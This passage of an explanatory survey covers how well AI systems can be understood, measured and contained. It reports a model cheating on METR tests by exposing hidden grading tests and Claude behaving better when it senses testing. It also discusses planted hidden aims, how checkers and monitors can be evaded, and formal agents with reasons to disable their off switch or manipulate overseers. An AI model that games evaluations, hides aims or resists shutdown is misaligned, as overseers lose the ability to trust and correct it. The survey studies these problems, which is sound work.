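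The few dozen strongest of these patterns at any moment, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage when the researchers removed the J-space, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell to nearly zero. So the lens shows a part of the model that matters a good deal for planning, at least in the Claude models tested. Shi and colleagues caution that Anthropic published the work itself and used proprietary models, and that they could find no replication by September 2026. Anthropic has released code for the method, so outsiders can try it on open-weight models.

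### How much remains unexplained

No single percentage measures how much of a model people understand. Researchers often report how much of the variation in activations their dictionary can reproduce, but that number can be very misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the variation. Nearly all of it lay along one direction, which the dictionaries copied almost perfectly, but they missed 33% of the variation outside that direction.

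If one direction carries 99.9% of the variation, all the others share the remaining 0.1%. A dictionary that loses a third of that 0.1% loses only about 0.03% of the total, so its overall score is still close to perfect. In the other models tested, the dictionaries also lost at least 12% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

A small share of the variation in a model's internal representations can also have most of the effect on its answers. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, typically 6 to 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. They then tried to change which item a model would name from a category. Swapping the part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the part outside it.

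A better test is to put the reconstructed activations back into the model and measure how well it still works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment of this kind on GPT-4. When a sparse dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power, so the reconstruction had clearly lost information that GPT-4 uses.

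Labels for a dictionary's entries can be convincing and still mislead. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers kept the entries close to their random starting values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. This dictionary scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions of its entries predict when they switch on, compared with 0.90 for one trained normally. People had apparently been giving sensible names to nearly arbitrary directions. Normal dictionaries did much better than one with randomly fixed entries on a harder test, in which researchers edited entries to control how a model completed a sentence, so training does find something real.

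Games provide a cleaner test because their rules determine what there is to find. In a model trained on chess moves, simple probes recovered the state of the board almost perfectly, scoring 0.98. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 on the same measure, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries built from an untrained network. The dictionaries therefore captured some, but not all, of what the model had learned about the board.

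Results like these led one of the main research groups to change course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes near-complete reverse-engineering of models as still "far out of reach" and reports that the errors of dictionary methods show no sign of going away. The team now works on narrower problems, such as finding out why a model did something alarming. Amodei had been more hopeful in April 2025, when he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. The two positions are closer than they sound, because diagnosing a model's problems doesn't require reverse-engineering nearly all of it. But Anthropic also aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei feared that systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" might arrive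 by then or sooner.

### Finding a hidden aim

Researchers can test their methods for diagnosing models by planting a fault and trying to find it. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to please the automated scorers used in AI training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. When the model began to answer ordinary requests, such as "What is 17 times 23?", the Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its internal words. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the planted aim. In a second model, trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared as it began harmless tasks.

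This result is impressive because nothing in the requests hinted at the aim. But the researchers knew which aim had been planted and counted words that fitted it. An auditor examining a new model would have to spot the relevant words among many innocent ones, and some lists make no sense to anyone. The lens also can show only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and a more unusual idea might not appear at all. An aim that arose by accident might also be less clearly defined than a planted one.

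Researchers have already used interpretability to correct a misleading safety test. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and if they behave better as a result, the test makes them look safer than they are. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's team, researchers then weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the signal by comparing a single pair of prompts, without a complete theory of the model. The 8% figure is uncertain, because changing a model's internals can have side effects that are hard to separate from the effect of removing test awareness.

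### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

Developers can predict one thing about a new model remarkably well. During training, they measure its loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that loss fell with computing power $C$ along a simple curve:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

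$C_0$ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Later work revised the details, but such curves are still useful. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Nobody can tell from an 11% reduction in loss whether the model will be able to find security flaws. In the same report, OpenAI described a test on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, in cases where a wise bet had lost or an unwise one had won. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting new capabilities and behaviour among the problems that interpretability might help with but has not solved.

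Averages over many tests rise more steadily. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Extending that line would have given a fair idea of how strong the best models would be overall, but not of which new abilities they would have.

A single benchmark can move much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar interactive environments, ARC Prize's best score went from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, when it ran the models with the same supporting software. (The 99.95% for GPT-6 comes from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's model.)

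The two records are compatible. Suppose the odds of success on such a test rise by the same factor every month, about 2.6. A score of 0.5% then becomes 1.3%, 3.4%, 8.4%, 19%, 39% and 63%. Most of the gain comes in the last two months, even though the odds grow at a constant rate. ARC-AGI-3 scores aren't simple odds of success, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a score near zero is poor evidence that an ability is far away. It also shows why the curve is hard to use for forecasting. A forecaster in March would have needed to know the monthly factor, and at scores that low a few lucky successes could change the estimate greatly.

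Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from a panel of specialists, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress substantially. Benchmark performance is not the same as practical ability, and the experts could still be right about how slowly AI changes the economy. For control, though, underestimating progress is more dangerous than overestimating it, because operators who plan around an underestimate will have their safeguards ready too late.

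### When the measuring tool fails

One of the best-known measures of progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit group that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people need for a range of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

$p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is 8 hours, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks. The horizon is not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026), and a model may finish an eight-hour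 human job in minutes.

For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the result to be in line with the trend. The method failed on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) found that this model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In some attempts the model exposed the hidden tests that METR used for marking, and in another it extracted code that contained the expected answer.

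| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which left little evidence of where the curve should fall. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the three estimates to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR does not consider any of the three robust.

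None of the scoring rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could underrate the model. For containment, a model's ability to get around a test's rules may matter more than its ability to do the task.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. The conclusion was probably right, but the trend is weak evidence for it, because testers examine each new model partly to see whether it departs from the trend. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that drew on its confidential information, although METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of them.

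### What operators need to know

Much of this missing knowledge matters little for control. Operators don't need to name a billion features, explain why a model chose one adjective over another, or predict the exact date of the next high score on a puzzle test.

Access limits and off switches help only while they hold, so developers need to know the most a model could do to these barriers. Judging a barrier sufficient for a model with an 11-hour horizon tells a developer very little if the true figure might be 270 hours. Developers also need to know this before the model is running. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to more than half in six months, which may be less time than it takes to build and test a new safeguard.

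Operators also need to know how often their methods miss a hidden aim. Suppose that 5% of models have one, and that a scan never raises a false alarm. If the scan catches 80% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 5% to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still about 4%. Researchers can plant aims in models to estimate the catch rate for the kinds they thought to plant, but the rate for aims that arise unplanned could be quite different.

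The same gap makes good behaviour hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported such faults and so might catch worse ones. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in observed misbehaviour could mean that training had worked or that monitoring had stopped working, and operators would need other evidence to tell which.

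Nanda proposes combining several methods, none of which has to be complete. Two scans that each miss 20% of hidden aims would together miss 4% if their errors were independent. But if both depend on the model representing its aim in words, they may miss the same 20%, in which case the second scan would add nothing.

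## What mathematical proofs say about containment

Unlike a test, a proof can settle a question about machines nobody has built yet. Several researchers have used theorems from the 1930s and 1950s to argue that people could never contain a superintelligent AI. The theorems are correct, but they are about whether one procedure can judge every possible program. The dispute is over how this applies to confining a particular system.

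### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts to ten finishes, or halts, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. The halting problem is to find a procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will halt. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year might halt the next day.

In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and halting if it is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program either way. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues,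 2025) compares the procedure to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. An author who reads the entry for her own book and does the opposite makes the catalogue wrong.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem is that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs do, such as ever printing the letter X, if some programs have that property and others don't. The same reasoning applies to harm, since some programs would harm people and others wouldn't. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as its length.

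### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this to AI. Suppose a procedure called `would_harm` always reports correctly whether running a program would harm people. Someone could use it to solve the halting problem for any program `T` and input `I`:

```
halts(T, I):
    trap = "run T on input I, sealed off from the outside world;
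            then harm people"
    return would_harm(trap)
```

1. While `T` runs, it can't harm anyone, because `trap` seals it off.
2. If `T` halts, `trap` goes on to harm people, so `would_harm` returns "yes".
3. If `T` runs forever, `trap` never reaches the harmful part, so `would_harm` returns "no".
4. So `halts` gives the right answer for every program and input, and it does so without running `trap`.
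5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so `would_harm` cannot exist.

To apply this argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Under their strict definition of containment, a control strategy has to stop the machine whenever it would harm people and let it run whenever it wouldn't. That requires computing `would_harm`, so they conclude that containment is "incomputable".

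This standard is much more demanding than keeping a system's effects within set limits. An operator who locks a machine in a vault and never lets it act has confined it, but she fails the definition because she has also blocked harmless programs. The proof relies on confinement, since its first step assumes that people can run any program without letting it affect the outside world.

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no single procedure can judge every program correctly. They do not prove that a given system can't be judged or confined. In a preprint with the same title, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called "such containment" impossible. The published version narrows this to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might work with a small rate of error. Alfonseca was more pessimistic when he told Motherboard that it would not be feasible to make sure a superintelligent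 AI would never harm people. He may be right, but that claim doesn't follow from the theorem.

### The reply from Cambridge

After press reports presented the paper as a refutation of AI safety research, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

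One of the paper's examples now supports this reply. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before halting, among programs with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

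CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run any program it is given, since designers could build one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that checks on restricted kinds of program would be useless here, because a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program. That doesn't follow, because programs that are easy to check, such as one that only prints "I am not dangerous", can be written in the same language.

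CSER is right about the logic, but its reply is less reassuring about current systems. It suggests writing code that is easy to verify, whereas the behaviour of today's models comes from training. Many agents also write and run new programs as they work, so checking one in advance means allowing for programs that don't exist yet.

Even a short program can be hard to certify as safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can currently certify the program. CSER concedes that real AI systems may be hard to predict in practice.

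### A checker that refuses what it cannot clear

Developers can get round the theorem by giving up on a correct verdict for every program. Suppose an agent writes small programs, and `send` is the only instruction that can move data off the computer. A checker reads each program before it runs and approves it only if `send` appears nowhere in the text. (The programs can't rewrite themselves or call other programs.)

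| Program | Would it ever send data? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Print 2 + 2 | No | Approve |
| If 1 = 2, `send` | No | Refuse |
| Look for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and `send` if there is one | Nobody knows | Refuse |
| `send` the customer list | Yes | Refuse |

This checker never approves a program that would send data, because a program can't carry out an instruction it doesn't contain. But it also refuses the second program, which is harmless, and perhaps the third.

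Pérez-Acle tested the same kind of rule on very simple machines to measure how many harmless ones a checker would refuse. Of the 2,744 possible machines with three states, 1,850 never did the forbidden thing. The checker approved 71.9% of those, or about 1,330, and refused the other 520 or so. With five states, it approved only 47.3% of the harmless machines. A similarly crude checker for a rule against revealing a secret did much worse, approving 35.3% of the harmless machines with three states and 10.9% with five.

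Better checkers reject fewer harmless programs. One that could evaluate conditions, for example, would approve "If 1 = 2, `send`". Pérez-Acle applied more thorough methods to all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. The methods determined whether a program would take the forbidden action in 98.2% of cases, and were never wrong. But no reliable checker can approve every harmless program. For any such checker, someone can write a program that searches for evidence of its own safety that the checker would accept, and sends data if it finds any. A reliable checker can't accept any such evidence, because the program would then find it and send data. The search therefore never succeeds and the program never sends anything, so it is a harmless program that the checker can't approve.

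Engineers already use checkers that reject some harmless programs. The one in the Linux operating system lets extension programs into its core only if it can prove them safe. A programmer whose harmless program is rejected can often rewrite it in a form the checker accepts, and an AI agent could do the same. Rejection is a much bigger problem when the job itself needs the dangerous instruction. An agent that answers customers' emails has to send data, so a ban on `send` would make it useless. Its operators need a finer rule about what it may send and to whom, which is harder to check.

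### Finite machines and time limits

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with $m$ bits of memory has only $2^m$ possible states. If it takes no outside input and runs for more than $2^m$ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Watching it for that many steps would therefore settle, in principle, whether it ever does anything forbidden. In practice this is hopeless, because even 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

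The question is easier with a time limit, because an operator can find out whether a program does anything forbidden within an hour by running it in a sandbox for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and, if it gets the answer with time to spare, do the opposite of what the checker predicted. He wrote such a program against each of eight checkers, and only the checker that simulated the program for the whole period was right.

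Awkward programs like these are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Among 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that about 1.6% would do the forbidden thing, and watching for 128 steps caught every unsafe program he had identified. Among the longest programs, watching for only eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. But random programs are weak evidence about the programs AI agents write, and an AI trying to get past a checker would be likely to write awkward ones on purpose.

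One pass through a language model takes a fixed number of steps, so it always halts. Melo and colleagues note that people could in theory check every possible input, but inputs of $L$ bits would require $2^L$ checks. As an alternative that takes less computation, they propose a filter that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a fixed harmless answer. The result always satisfies the filter, but they admit that the hard part is writing a filter that captures what people want.

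An agent also calls its model repeatedly, and a guarantee about one output doesn't extend to the whole sequence, which may never end. Melo and colleagues propose forcing every system to stop after a fixed number of steps. This would make its behaviour possible to check in principle, though they acknowledge that it wouldn't make the behaviour good.

### Limits that need no prediction

The theorem doesn't apply to the access limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because those limits don't depend on a judgment about the program. Similarly, a monitor that blocks `send` doesn't have to predict whether the program will use that instruction, because it acts when the program tries to use it.

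But the monitor has to recognise what it should block, and harming people isn't a specific instruction like `send`. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the machine has a ready-made instruction for harming people. A real agent might do harm with an email that persuades an employee to do something foolish, and a monitor might not detect anything unusual in it.

Some rules are also harder to monitor than others. Pérez-Acle shows that monitoring can confirm that a program has broken a rule of the form "never do this", but not that it never will. A rule of the form "always respond eventually" is even harder to monitor, because a system that hasn't responded yet may still do so. An operator who requires an AI to stop "eventually" when told to could wait forever without catching a violation. If she requires it to stop within ten seconds, she will know after ten seconds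 whether it has obeyed that order, but not whether it will obey the next one.

### The order to disobey

To support his claim that no grade of control gives people both control and safety, Yampolskiy offers a paradox about an AI that carries out every order literally. Someone orders it to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. He modelled the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements cannot be proved.

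The paradox proves that nothing can obey every order people can phrase. The same is true of soldiers, yet armies can still control them. "Stop" contains no contradiction, so the paradox doesn't show that people can't stop a machine. Designers can also restrict the orders a machine accepts so that "disobey" isn't one of them. Yampolskiy distinguishes his order from merely impossible ones, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, but in both cases the fault lies in the order. An AI that replied that it couldn't comply would not have escaped human control.

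He gives a philosophical argument against an AI that acts on what people would want if they were wiser. He holds that such wishes would differ so much from ours that the AI would be serving somebody else. That may be a good reason not to build such an AI, but it depends on contestable claims about values and personal identity.

Yampolskiy then borrows theorems from other fields to argue that controlling AI would require solving problems proved to be unsolvable. Many of the theorems are sound, but he usually applies them to AI by analogy.

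| Borrowed result | What it establishes | Bearing on containment |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of inference | No control device works perfectly in all situations, and no two distinct devices can control each other | A proof about perfect or mutual control; people may still control a given machine |
| Population ethics | No ranking of populations satisfies every one of several attractive principles | A proof about what an AI should aim for, not about stopping it |
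| Fair classification | An imperfect classifier generally can't meet three standards of fairness at once if groups differ | Only an analogy |
| Messages from aliens | Nobody can be certain of having made a complex message harmless | An argument by analogy, though a fair warning about reading an AI's output |

On Rice's theorem, Yampolskiy accepts that designers needn't deal with an arbitrary AI. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that people would be "toast" if they had to control a machine that had arrived from outer space. But Yampolskiy estimates that the first general AI would probably be arbitrary anyway. About 100 of the 10,000 people at a large AI conference might attend its safety workshop. If safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91% chance that it would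 be arbitrary.

This argument is a guess about research priorities, not a proof. It also changes the meaning of "arbitrary", because Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, and a carelessly built AI is still one particular program. Yampolskiy does have a point that an AI nobody designed for verification may be too hard for people to verify. Developers who worry about safety face the same problem, since they train their models in much the same way as careless ones.

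### Newer impossibility results

Several papers from 2026 extend these arguments. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) cite Turing and Gödel to describe perfect alignment as "mathematically unattainable". They propose letting AI agents with different motivations keep one another in check. But a proof that no method can always recognise an aligned system would not show that every system is misaligned. Their experiments don't test the mathematical claim, since they used ten debates among language models to measure how contrarian models changed the opinions of others.

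*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) finds the same obstacle when a system modifies itself and when people ask a more capable AI to verify the system, since someone then has to verify that AI too. The argument assumes that general intelligence requires the ability to run any program and to modify itself without limit. CSER disputed the first assumption in 2021, and a developer might not allow unlimited self-modification.

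*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) takes self-modification more constructively. A gate accepts or rejects each change that a system proposes to itself, and it has to meet two conditions:

$$\sum_n \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_n \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty$$

Here $\delta_n$ is the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step $n$, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is the probability that it accepts a beneficial one. The first condition keeps the total risk bounded, and the second lets the system keep improving. A gate that always accepts 1% of unsafe changes fails the first condition. After 300 unsafe proposals, there is about a 95% chance that it has accepted at least one. If the error rate instead started at 1% and fell to a quarter of that, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on, the total risk would never exceed about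 1.6%. The paper proves that safe self-improvement is impossible under some conditions on the gate and possible under others.

### Systems that come with proofs

If no checker can find a safety proof for every program, people can require the AI to supply one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that even an AI nobody understands should have to prove that each action it recommends is safe. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it, so a simple program could check the work of a very capable AI. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the system takes no action without a proof. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed set of formal rules can certify every safe behaviour beyond a certain complexity, and similarly recommends that each decision come with its own certificate.

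Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path that guarantees controlled AGI. If a guarantee means a proof, their claim is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't show that people can obtain such proofs.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out what such a guarantee needs. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can limit the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out.

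Critics object that a proof is only as good as its model of the world. Suppose a delivery robot must be able to stop within 2 metres. Its stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is how hard it can brake. If the world model sets $a$ to 4 metres per second squared, the verifier can prove that 4 metres per second is a safe speed, because the stopping distance is 16 ÷ 8 = 2 metres. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 4 metres to stop and may hit someone, although the proof contains no mistake. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes the general point that formal guarantees hold in the ideal model and apply to reality only as far as the model describes it well. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users that a piece of his code might have bugs because he had proved it correct but had not tried it.

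Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that the world model needn't be complete and should err on the side of caution where possible. If the robot's designers assume braking of only 1 metre per second squared, the verifier will limit the robot to 2 metres per second. The robot is then safe on much slipperier floors, but it moves at half the speed. The designers still have to think of slippery floors. For an AI that advises a government, they would have to model how people respond to advice, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research priority but describes suitable world models as "challenging to construct".

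It also describes extracting some of what a trained model has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code that people can verify, which avoids having to verify the whole model. This would work for only part of the model's knowledge. A physicist, for example, can write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that recognises her mother the way her brain does.

Proofs look most promising for containment itself, because the world model then has to describe only computers, not people. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proving that sensitive processes stay isolated and that an agent can reach only approved systems. It acknowledges that this can't remove every risk, but expects AI coding agents to make such proofs much easier to produce. The approach is appealing because the isolation holds whatever the AI is trying to do. *Containment Verification* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle,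 "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment".

Even models of computers can be wrong. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that let programs read memory the hardware was supposed to keep from them. A proof of isolation that assumed the processors worked as intended would have missed both flaws. This is why proposals for provably safe AI often include monitoring after deployment. According to *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), the system should move to a safe state if its observed behaviour departs from the world model. Its operators then need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the proof's assumptions.

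## Formal models of an AI that can be switched off

An off switch can stop a program without anyone having to prove anything about that program, as long as the program does not interfere with the switch. Whether a capable agent would interfere depends on its goals. Several researchers have studied this using simplified mathematical agents that always choose the action with the best expected result for their goals. In these models, an agent with an ordinary goal often has a reason to interfere with its off switch, and removing that reason without creating new problems has turned out to be hard.

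### The coffee argument

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with almost any goal have a reason to keep running, because a stopped agent can't pursue its goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a more general thesis, instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to share some intermediate aims, such as survival, because these help with a wide range of goals. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Russell reasons that the robot will want to disable its off switch, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

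Suppose a robot sent to fetch coffee succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off on the way. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If it can disable the switch first, and the delay lowers its chance of success only to 94%, it is more likely to succeed by disabling the switch, so it has a reason to do so even without a survival instinct. This calculation assumes that fetching coffee is the robot's only goal. A robot that gave enough weight to its owner's wishes would leave the switch alone.

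The argument also applies only to agents that know about the switch and can affect whether people use it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did, so its goals don't affect whether it gets shut down.

### What a corrigible agent would need

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, hold that a corrigible agent, besides accepting correction, must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, that it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and that it must preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. To make the problem manageable, they considered only an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

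1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get anyone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

They knew of no design that met all five.

Soares and colleagues object to penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button, because the agent would still have an incentive to influence people and would search for ways the penalty didn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

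Developers could instead reward the agent for shutting down, but choosing the size of the reward is hard. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for normal operation, there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can change that person's mind by giving up 1 unit of reward. If shutdown is worth 2, the agent gets an average of 6 by leaving the person alone and 9 by talking them out of pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 18, it gets an average of 14 by leaving them alone and at least 17 by provoking them into pressing it. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something harmful on purpose so that its programmers would press it.

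If shutdown is worth exactly 10, the agent gains nothing by interfering, but the right figure changes whenever its prospects do. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an AI indifferent to its own destruction. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, and an AI with no reason to take the detonator away. Soares and colleagues wrote a version of this for the shutdown button:

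$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

$U_N$ is the value of normal operation, $U_S$ rewards shutting down, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's expectation given what it has already done. The correction $f$ compensates the agent so that it expects the same value whether or not somebody presses the button. The agent then shuts down when told to, and it won't give up any value to make a button press more or less likely.

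This design fails in two ways, one of which concerns machines that the agent programs. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and a little extra work would make the machines obey the shutdown button too. The agent won't do the work, since the correction also offsets any utility the agent would lose because of them in a shutdown. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, helps to reveal this failure by treating an agent's decision to obey and the shutdown of the agent and all its subagents as separate events, so an agent could obey while its cranes kept moving.

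The other failure is that the agent would arrange to shut down after any bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent then expects 10 if nobody presses the button, and the correction gives it 10 if the arm does, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the correction might solve this, but they considered the construction machinery a harder problem.

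### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but which is unsure what they are. It can therefore learn something about them from her decision to switch it off. The robot can act at once without giving her a chance to object, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always knows what is good for her, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by deferring to her and not disabling the off switch.

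If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, she sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a bad one:

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

| Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The robot does better by deferring to the human than by acting on its own only if she errs less than 40% of the time. If she errs 50% of the time, her decision gives the robot no information.

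Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − $e$), where $e$ is the probability that the human errs. Deferring gains nothing even if she never errs, and if she errs 5% of the time it lowers the expected value by 0.5. More generally, if the stakes are equal on both sides and the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, deferring beats acting only if $e < 1 - p$, that is, if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

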